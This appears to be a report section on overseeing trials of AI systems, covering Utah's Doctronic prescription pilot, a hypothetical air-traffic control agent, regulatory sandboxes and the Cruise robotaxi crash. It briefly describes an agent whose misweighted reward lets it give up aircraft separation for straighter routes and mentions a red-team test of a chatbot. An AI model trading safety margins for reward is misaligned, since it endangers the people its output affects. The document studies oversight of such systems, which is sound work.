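Utah's draft law on clinical AI, which the Office posted on 24 November 2026, would require hospitals to keep part of such a record for every AI tool. According to Nonalgorithmic, a hospital would have to state in writing which version it uses and on which patients, who may act on the output, when a clinician must review it, who is told about failures and who is legally responsible. These are useful details about a tool's current state, but a trial also needs a record of its history.

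The history should include the reasons for design choices. In the example of the misweighted reward, the engineers might have recorded that they first set a penalty of 500 points for letting aircraft come too close, then reduced it to 100 because the agent was sending aircraft on long detours. Anyone investigating a tight turn would then know to check the penalty, and anyone proposing to raise it would know why it had been lowered.

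The record should give the dates and places the training data came from, what the team left out, and any known errors. A new board member considering a wider trial would need to know, for instance, which flights Project Bluebird's digital twin excludes. The record should also show when each version of the system started and stopped running, so that investigators can tell which version produced the advice a controller saw. It should include the board's decisions, the options it rejected, and any dissent.

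Utah's pilots show how quickly people can lose track of basic facts. In a letter, the licensing board dated Doctronic's agreement to 6 January 2026, more than two months after the parties had signed it. That agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the Office's FAQ mentions up to two extensions. In the second stage of the acne pilot, doctors will review prescriptions daily according to ASCO AI in Oncology, but weekly according to the Office's general description of such pilots. The Office helpfully publishes the signed agreements, but it lists its changes to Doctronic's terms without dates or reasons. A single dated page with the current terms and every earlier version would let anyone check which rule applied when a patient renewed a prescription.

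### How review decays

Boards tend to become less demanding over time. After ten uneventful meetings, members may read the papers less carefully and approve whatever the team proposes. A board's review can fail in the same ways as a clinician's review of an AI's output. Under the draft Utah law, a clinician's review isn't meaningful if, for example, the reviewer confirms only that the system ran or that a form is complete, or has too many cases, too little time or too little information.

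Workload is the most obvious cause. The Office asked Utah's licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. Full proposals typically run 20 to 50 pages, so if all 40 reached that stage, the board would have 800 to 2,000 pages to read. Its June meeting, devoted to AI, lasted about two hours, which would allow three minutes for each proposal. The September agenda listed the working group's update alongside five appointments about individual practitioners (Utah Medical Licensing Board, *Agenda*, 2026). A working group can get through more than the full board, but 40 proposals would still be a lot of work for people with other jobs.

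A board that keeps approving a trial may have stopped paying attention, or the trial may be going well. One way to find out is to plant an error in the board's papers, such as a table that combines data from two versions of the system, and see whether anyone notices. The chair would have to know about the error and correct it before the board made its decision. Another way is to ask a different member at each meeting to prepare the best case for stopping the trial.

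A board can also change its criteria to fit the results. Suppose the limit for unsafe advice is 1%, and the trial reaches 1.3% without an accident. The board might reason that 1% was only a guess and raise the limit to 1.5%. If the rate then reaches 1.7%, the board might raise the limit to 2% for the same reason. Each step looks reasonable, but the board would have doubled the limit without new evidence about how much harm is acceptable. The team should show the original limit beside the current one in every report and apply a new limit only to future cases.

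Some changes to the criteria give no cause for suspicion. Utah's decision to require 250 renewals in each group of drugs made the test harder for Doctronic to pass, so it could not have been meant to turn a disappointing result into a pass. Boards should be most wary of a change that loosens a limit, comes from someone who has seen the results, and is made just before a decision that depends on it.

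A trial team may never make the measurements it postpones. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it and the company had agreed to focus on safety data first and leave most measurements of economic and public health outcomes for later phases. The office therefore did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes, such as praise for the service's round-the-clock availability and its support for several languages.

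As long as a doctor has to approve every renewal, nobody can measure how much time patients would save without that step. But other measurements could have started at once, such as how long patients had waited for renewals before the pilot and how many had run out of their medicine. These figures would test the founders' main argument, that patients come to harm because they can't get renewals in time. Some are also hard to collect later, because patients forget how long they waited.

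Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, so when the first term ended in October, the Office may have had little more evidence of benefit than it had in the spring. In that case, it would have had to decide on an extension knowing something about the pilot's risks but very little about how patients benefited. A board can avoid this by setting a date for each postponed measurement, naming a person responsible for it, and refusing to extend the trial until it has either the result or a written explanation of why the measurement is no longer worth making.

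## Regulators as observers and supervisors

A regulator has legal duties before a trial starts and after it ends, whereas an oversight board exists only for the length of the trial. The regulator can take part in four roles. As an observer, it watches and sees some of the records but doesn't run any part of the trial. As an adviser, it tells the organisation how it thinks the rules apply. As a party to a waiver, it agrees to relax a rule for a limited time, on conditions. As a supervisor, it has the legal power to demand changes or halt the trial.

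| Role | What it sees | What it may demand | What its presence implies about approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Whatever the trial's terms allow, from the full logs to a slide show | Nothing, unless the terms provide for it | Nothing, though outsiders may assume otherwise |
| Adviser | The plans and questions the organisation brings | More detail before it gives a view | At most, that the plan seems to fit the rules on the facts given |
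| Party to a waiver | What the company must report under the agreement | Anything in the agreement, on pain of losing the waiver | It accepts this use, for now, on the stated conditions |
| Supervisor | Whatever the law entitles it to inspect | Documents, changes or a halt | It has approved the trial, or has found no reason to stop it |

A regulator can hold several of these roles at once, and the people involved may disagree about which one an official is in. For example, a visiting official might sit through an air traffic session in which the agent's radar data are a minute old. The trial team may assume that the official would have objected to anything unsafe, while the official may think the visit is only for learning. Neither would then have checked whether the delay is safe, because each would be relying on the other to do it.

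### The CAA at a trial with no certification route

In the Turing Institute's scenario, the CAA sends observers, but it would also be a supervisor. Under UK air traffic rules, NATS must notify the CAA before changing the systems it uses to control traffic. If the CAA decides to review a change, NATS needs approval before introducing it. Introducing an agent whose advice reaches a working controller would very probably count as such a change. The CAA could therefore let a small, well-protected trial go ahead even without a way to certify the agent for routine use.

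The UK Civil Aviation Authority's published policy on AI consists mostly of principles. *Building Trust in AI* (2024) adapts five from the government's approach: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful outcome. In one worked example, an automated air traffic system meets set targets for loss of separation and collision risk, puts those targets ahead of moving more traffic, and records every observation, calculation and instruction. The air navigation provider in the example has procedures for deciding who is accountable after a hazardous incident.

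Some of this would be hard for the agent in the scenario to satisfy, because its reward lets it give up some separation for a straighter route. NATS would have to show that the agent doesn't do this when separation matters.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority writes that "it may be proposed" that a high-risk aviation system will not get approval if it isn't explainable or transparent enough. It adds that what counts as acceptable will change as people find new ways to explain complex systems. This is tentative, but it suggests that good governance might be enough to get an opaque agent into a trial but not into service.

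The principles don't include a pass mark, a test of explainability or a limit on the size of a trial, and they don't cover what an observer may see or do. The air traffic example is only an illustration. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) acknowledged in *CAA's Response to Emerging AI-Enabled Automation* (2024) that it might have to adapt its traditional methods for systems whose decisions are opaque, and proposed a central AI team. For 2026/27, the CAA plans to map how the industry uses AI and to look for gaps and overlaps in existing rules.

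NATS couldn't count a successful trial as part of certification, because nobody knows yet what else certification would require. To reduce the risk of collecting the wrong evidence, it could ask the CAA before the trial which records a future assessor would want. The CAA would then also be acting as an adviser, as it already does for other companies through its innovation service.

### How real schemes let companies in and out

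Regulators elsewhere have set up formal schemes for testing AI. Many call them sandboxes, meaning supervised settings where a company can test a product while the regulator learns about it.

| Scheme | Entry | Supervision | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's regulatory relief | Company shows expertise, funds, likely benefits, a plan for the risks and a limited scale | Monthly reports and meetings, plus audits | 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions, or whenever the state ends it |
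| UK AI Airlock (medical devices) | Product offers a benefit to patients and raises an unsettled regulatory question | Regulator and outside experts agree on tests and discuss the results | Published findings; the product still needs normal clearance |
| UK AI Live Testing (finance) | Firm has a system close to real use | Regulator and a technical partner work with the firm on testing and monitoring | Firm decides whether to deploy, under the normal rules |
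| EU AI Act sandbox | Company agrees a plan with a national authority | Authority gives guidance and can suspend the testing | Exit report, which can support a later approval |
| EU AI Act real-world testing | Authority approves a plan; participants normally give informed consent | Authority can inspect unannounced, and suspend or end the test | Six months, with one possible extension of six more |

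Utah's scheme is the clearest case of setting a rule aside. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024, amended 2026) contains the five entry conditions in the table, none of which requires evidence that the system already works safely. In practice, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks for much more. It sends the full proposal to outside reviewers and runs its own tests to try to break the product. But according to its description of the process, it also accepts "concrete commitments" to build some safeguards later. That is reasonable if each safeguard has to be working before the stage that depends on it.

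The law limits a pilot to three years in total, and it is unclear what a successful company would do after that. Nonalgorithmic reports that under the draft law Utah posted in November, an AI system that acts before a clinician has reviewed its specific output could operate only under a temporary pilot agreement. Checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them afterwards, would not count as review. Both later phases of Doctronic's prescription pilot would therefore need an agreement, and if the legislature passed the draft unchanged, the company would have no permanent status to move to. Much like the CAA, Utah would be able to allow a trial but not the permanent use of a system that had succeeded in one.

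The two British schemes leave the normal rules in place. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, ran a pilot of the AI Airlock from 2024 to the spring of 2025. Four products completed it, including software that drafts the summary of a radiology report and a service that monitors AI tools already working in hospitals. The tests concerned how to explain a system's output, limit invented statements and notice when performance declines after a product goes on sale. The MHRA published the findings in 2025 as lessons for future guidance, and a second group of seven products followed. The MHRA did not approve any product through the scheme.

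The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened AI Live Testing in autumn 2025, with NatWest, Monzo and Santander among the first firms. Participating firms keep all their usual duties to customers. The FCA planned to publish an evaluation around the end of 2026, so little can be said yet about whether the scheme finds problems the firms would have missed.

Every EU country must have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. Amendments to the AI Act moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. Spain began early, choosing 12 systems in 2025 and publishing compliance guides at the end of that year. Few companies need a sandbox yet, because the main rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

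The schemes differ most in what a company gains afterwards from taking part. In the EU, the bodies that assess a product must take a sandbox's exit report into account favourably, so the sandbox authority's opinion has some weight in the later approval. Under Utah law, taking part is not an endorsement by the state. The MHRA and FCA schemes give a company useful advice and probably a better application, but no formal credit. An organisation should know which of these benefits to expect before it involves a regulator.

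### Judging a trial that the regulator helped to design

A regulator may find it hard to conclude that a trial has failed after negotiating its terms, announcing it to the press and promising lawmakers that it will be useful. Utah's Office is a good test of this concern because it both grants relief from the rules and judges the results. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026) describes the Office as set up to develop policy and to lower barriers to new AI products.

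The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy decided in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) not to require Doctronic to obtain a patient's health records, or arrange a free video appointment, before the AI could renew a prescription. It had respectable reasons, including that 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider and might lose access under a strict rule. But the Office also argued that the value of the pilot's data was likely to outweigh the remaining risks. An office whose job is to learn from pilots will naturally value that data more highly than a patient with failing kidneys might.

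Other proposals in the same memo went against the company's interests. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals under the pilot from the cap. It also wanted current laboratory results on file before the AI could keep renewing certain blood thinners. These changes are expensive for Doctronic, so the Office isn't simply protecting its partner. However, they all help the pilot continue, and they don't show whether the Office would end one that was failing. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, written by outsiders, had already pointed out the liability problem in March, two months before the memo.

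The audits are a bigger weakness. The Office must by law audit each company regularly while its agreement lasts, and it states in its FAQ that it verifies key figures "rather than accepting them". Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises an investigation by Utah journalists, published in late October, which found that the state was only then reviewing Doctronic's results, about ten months into the pilot, and was using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

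The journalists also obtained numbers that the published percentages had left out. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. According to the results published in May, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since many patients may have given up, or failed an identity check, before the AI reached a recommendation. But readers of the May results could easily have thought that the AI was handling most requests. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI because of a safety concern. How serious that is depends on how many renewals they reviewed.

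One defence of the arrangement is that somebody has to run such trials. Omaar (2026), in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare*, argues that avoiding AI is not the same as making it safe, and that a sandbox can give patients useful tools while limiting the risk. That is a good argument for having a sandbox, but it doesn't establish who should judge the results. A better defence is that officials who helped to design a trial know where it is weak. Someone who negotiated the list of drugs, for example, will know which ones were disputed.

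A regulator can keep that knowledge and reduce the conflict by having one team negotiate the terms and another, under a different manager, judge the results against criteria that both teams published beforehand. The expiry dates in Utah's agreements also help, and would help more if the Office had to publish its reasons for each renewal.

### Utah's turn to outside evaluators

In March 2026 there were no plans for an independent evaluation of Doctronic's pilot. On 5 October, the Utah Department of Commerce announced that the state would work with third-party evaluators. The Office now says that evaluators it has approved will vet new proposals. For pilots in which AI can begin a treatment, it says auditing firms and academic health organisations will also examine decision logs, with patients' identities removed, and test the safeguards to verify the developers' claims.

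The second job matters more because the Office already had outside help with proposals, including a roster of healthcare professionals that it opened with its *Call for Reviewers* (2026). Those reviewers can find flaws in a company's plan, but they can't tell from a proposal whether the company is following it.

Early in the pilot, the Office had also received the results of a third-party red-team test of Doctronic's chatbot, which found potential weaknesses when someone used the chatbot with hostile intent. The Office concluded that existing safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. That may well be right, but the Office's public update gave the Office's judgement of the findings rather than the red team's. Evaluators who can publish their own conclusions are a much stronger check than those who report privately to the office that chose them.

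It also isn't clear how separate the evaluators will be from the pilots. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the Office signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, among others, to test tools and report back. The contracts could involve judging other companies' products or trying them in the health systems' own clinics. A hospital that has installed a tool and trained its staff on it has some of the same reasons as the Office to hope it works.

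Access to logs also has limits. With patients' identities removed, an evaluator can't look up information the chatbot wasn't given, such as the kidney test in the metformin example, so some patients would have to agree to share their full records.

The workload is growing too. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, Vaidya (2026) reported three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. If the Office approves pilots faster than its evaluators can examine them, it will again rely on the companies' own figures.

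### What an observer's silence is worth

Another objection is that an observer who never comments can make a trial look safer without making it safer. How strongly the observer's silence counts as evidence of safety depends on what the observer can see.

Suppose 20 of every 100 trials have a serious fault. An observer with full access to the records would object to 16 of those 20 and to none of the sound trials. Only four of the remaining 84 trials are faulty, so when this observer doesn't object, the chance of a serious fault falls from 20% to about 5%. An observer who only attends the company's presentations might object to two of the 20. That leaves 18 faulty trials among the remaining 98, so the chance falls only to about 18%. The public can't tell the two observers apart, because in both cases a regulator was present and raised no concerns.

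Under the EU's rules for real-world testing, if the authority doesn't respond to a plan within 30 days, the tester may treat it as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. This protects companies from official delays, but it also means a plan can be approved without anyone at the authority having read it.

Utah has tried to stop companies from using the state's credibility to promote themselves. Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising or media without written approval. But the state was less careful in its own January press release, which it titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. A patient who reads that title is unlikely to guess that the state doesn't endorse the product.

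### Whether firms hide more when a regulator is watching

Companies may also tell a regulator less than they would tell a private adviser, because anything they admit could lead to a penalty. Suppose admitting a fault would lead to a pause in the trial that cost the company £1 million, while hiding it would cost £5 million if the regulator found out. A company that cared only about money would hide the fault whenever it thought the chance of discovery was below 20%.

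A regulator can make it less risky for companies to be honest. In an EU sandbox, the authorities can't fine a company under the AI Act if it has followed the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, although people it harms can still seek compensation. Confidentiality also reduces the risk. Utah treats application materials as protected records, which its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can share with licensing boards and evaluators, according to the office's *Contact Us* page. Because confidentiality also limits what the public sees, it should cover trade secrets and patients' details but not the number of cases or serious errors.

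The other response is to make omissions more likely to be discovered. If officials can read the original logs whenever they like, a company gains little by leaving something out of its report, so the objection is strongest when a regulator depends on what the company chooses to show.

### What Cruise showed officials

The October 2023 robotaxi crash in San Francisco is a well-documented case of that dependence, and it is useful for examining what officials learn when a company controls the evidence. It does not show how well people supervise AI advice, because the system drove the car itself and no person approved each decision.

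On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which was owned mostly by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the type of collision, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met state and federal officials the next day. It later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told them, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The investigators found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings. Cruise's representatives planned to play the video and rely on it to show what had happened. They didn't point out the dragging, and in some meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly.

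California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The department could have halted the cars at any time, but it lacked the information that would have given it a reason to.

Quinn Emanuel's inquiry, which Cruise paid for, blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It did not find that the evidence established intent to mislead them. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million federal penalty over crash reports that left out the dragging. It then admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a further $500,000.

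It hardly matters to an observer whether an omission is deliberate. An official who had been able to open the car's full recording, instead of watching it over a video call, would have seen the dragging either way. A written request to list every movement the vehicle made from one minute before the collision until it was switched off would also have helped, because it is much harder to leave something out of the answer than out of a presentation.

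### The minimum terms for an observer

A regulator should agree to three terms before it sends an observer, and should decline to attend without them.

The observer needs direct, read-only access to the original logs, including recommendations, screen displays, overrides and incident reports, without having to ask an engineer for each file. The trial team shouldn't be able to see which entries the observer opens, or it may guess what the observer suspects. The observer can check the team's reports against the logs. If 60 randomly chosen entries all match, the 3/n rule implies, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 5% of entries are misreported. Omitted entries need a separate check, such as starting from the radio recordings and looking for the matching advice in the log.

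The second is a route to the oversight board. The observer should be able to put an item on the agenda, speak to the board without the engineers or managers present, and get a written answer by a fixed date. Between meetings, the observer needs the safety officer's phone number and the same right as any controller to ask for a pause.

The third is a statement of what power the observer has over the trial, or that the observer has none. For the air traffic trial, the terms might read: "The CAA's observer cannot halt the trial but may ask the safety officer to pause it. The CAA keeps all its legal powers, and its duty inspector can use them at any time. Neither the observer's presence nor the observer's silence is approval of the agent." NATS should give this wording to the controllers and the board before the first session, and include it in anything it publishes about the trial.
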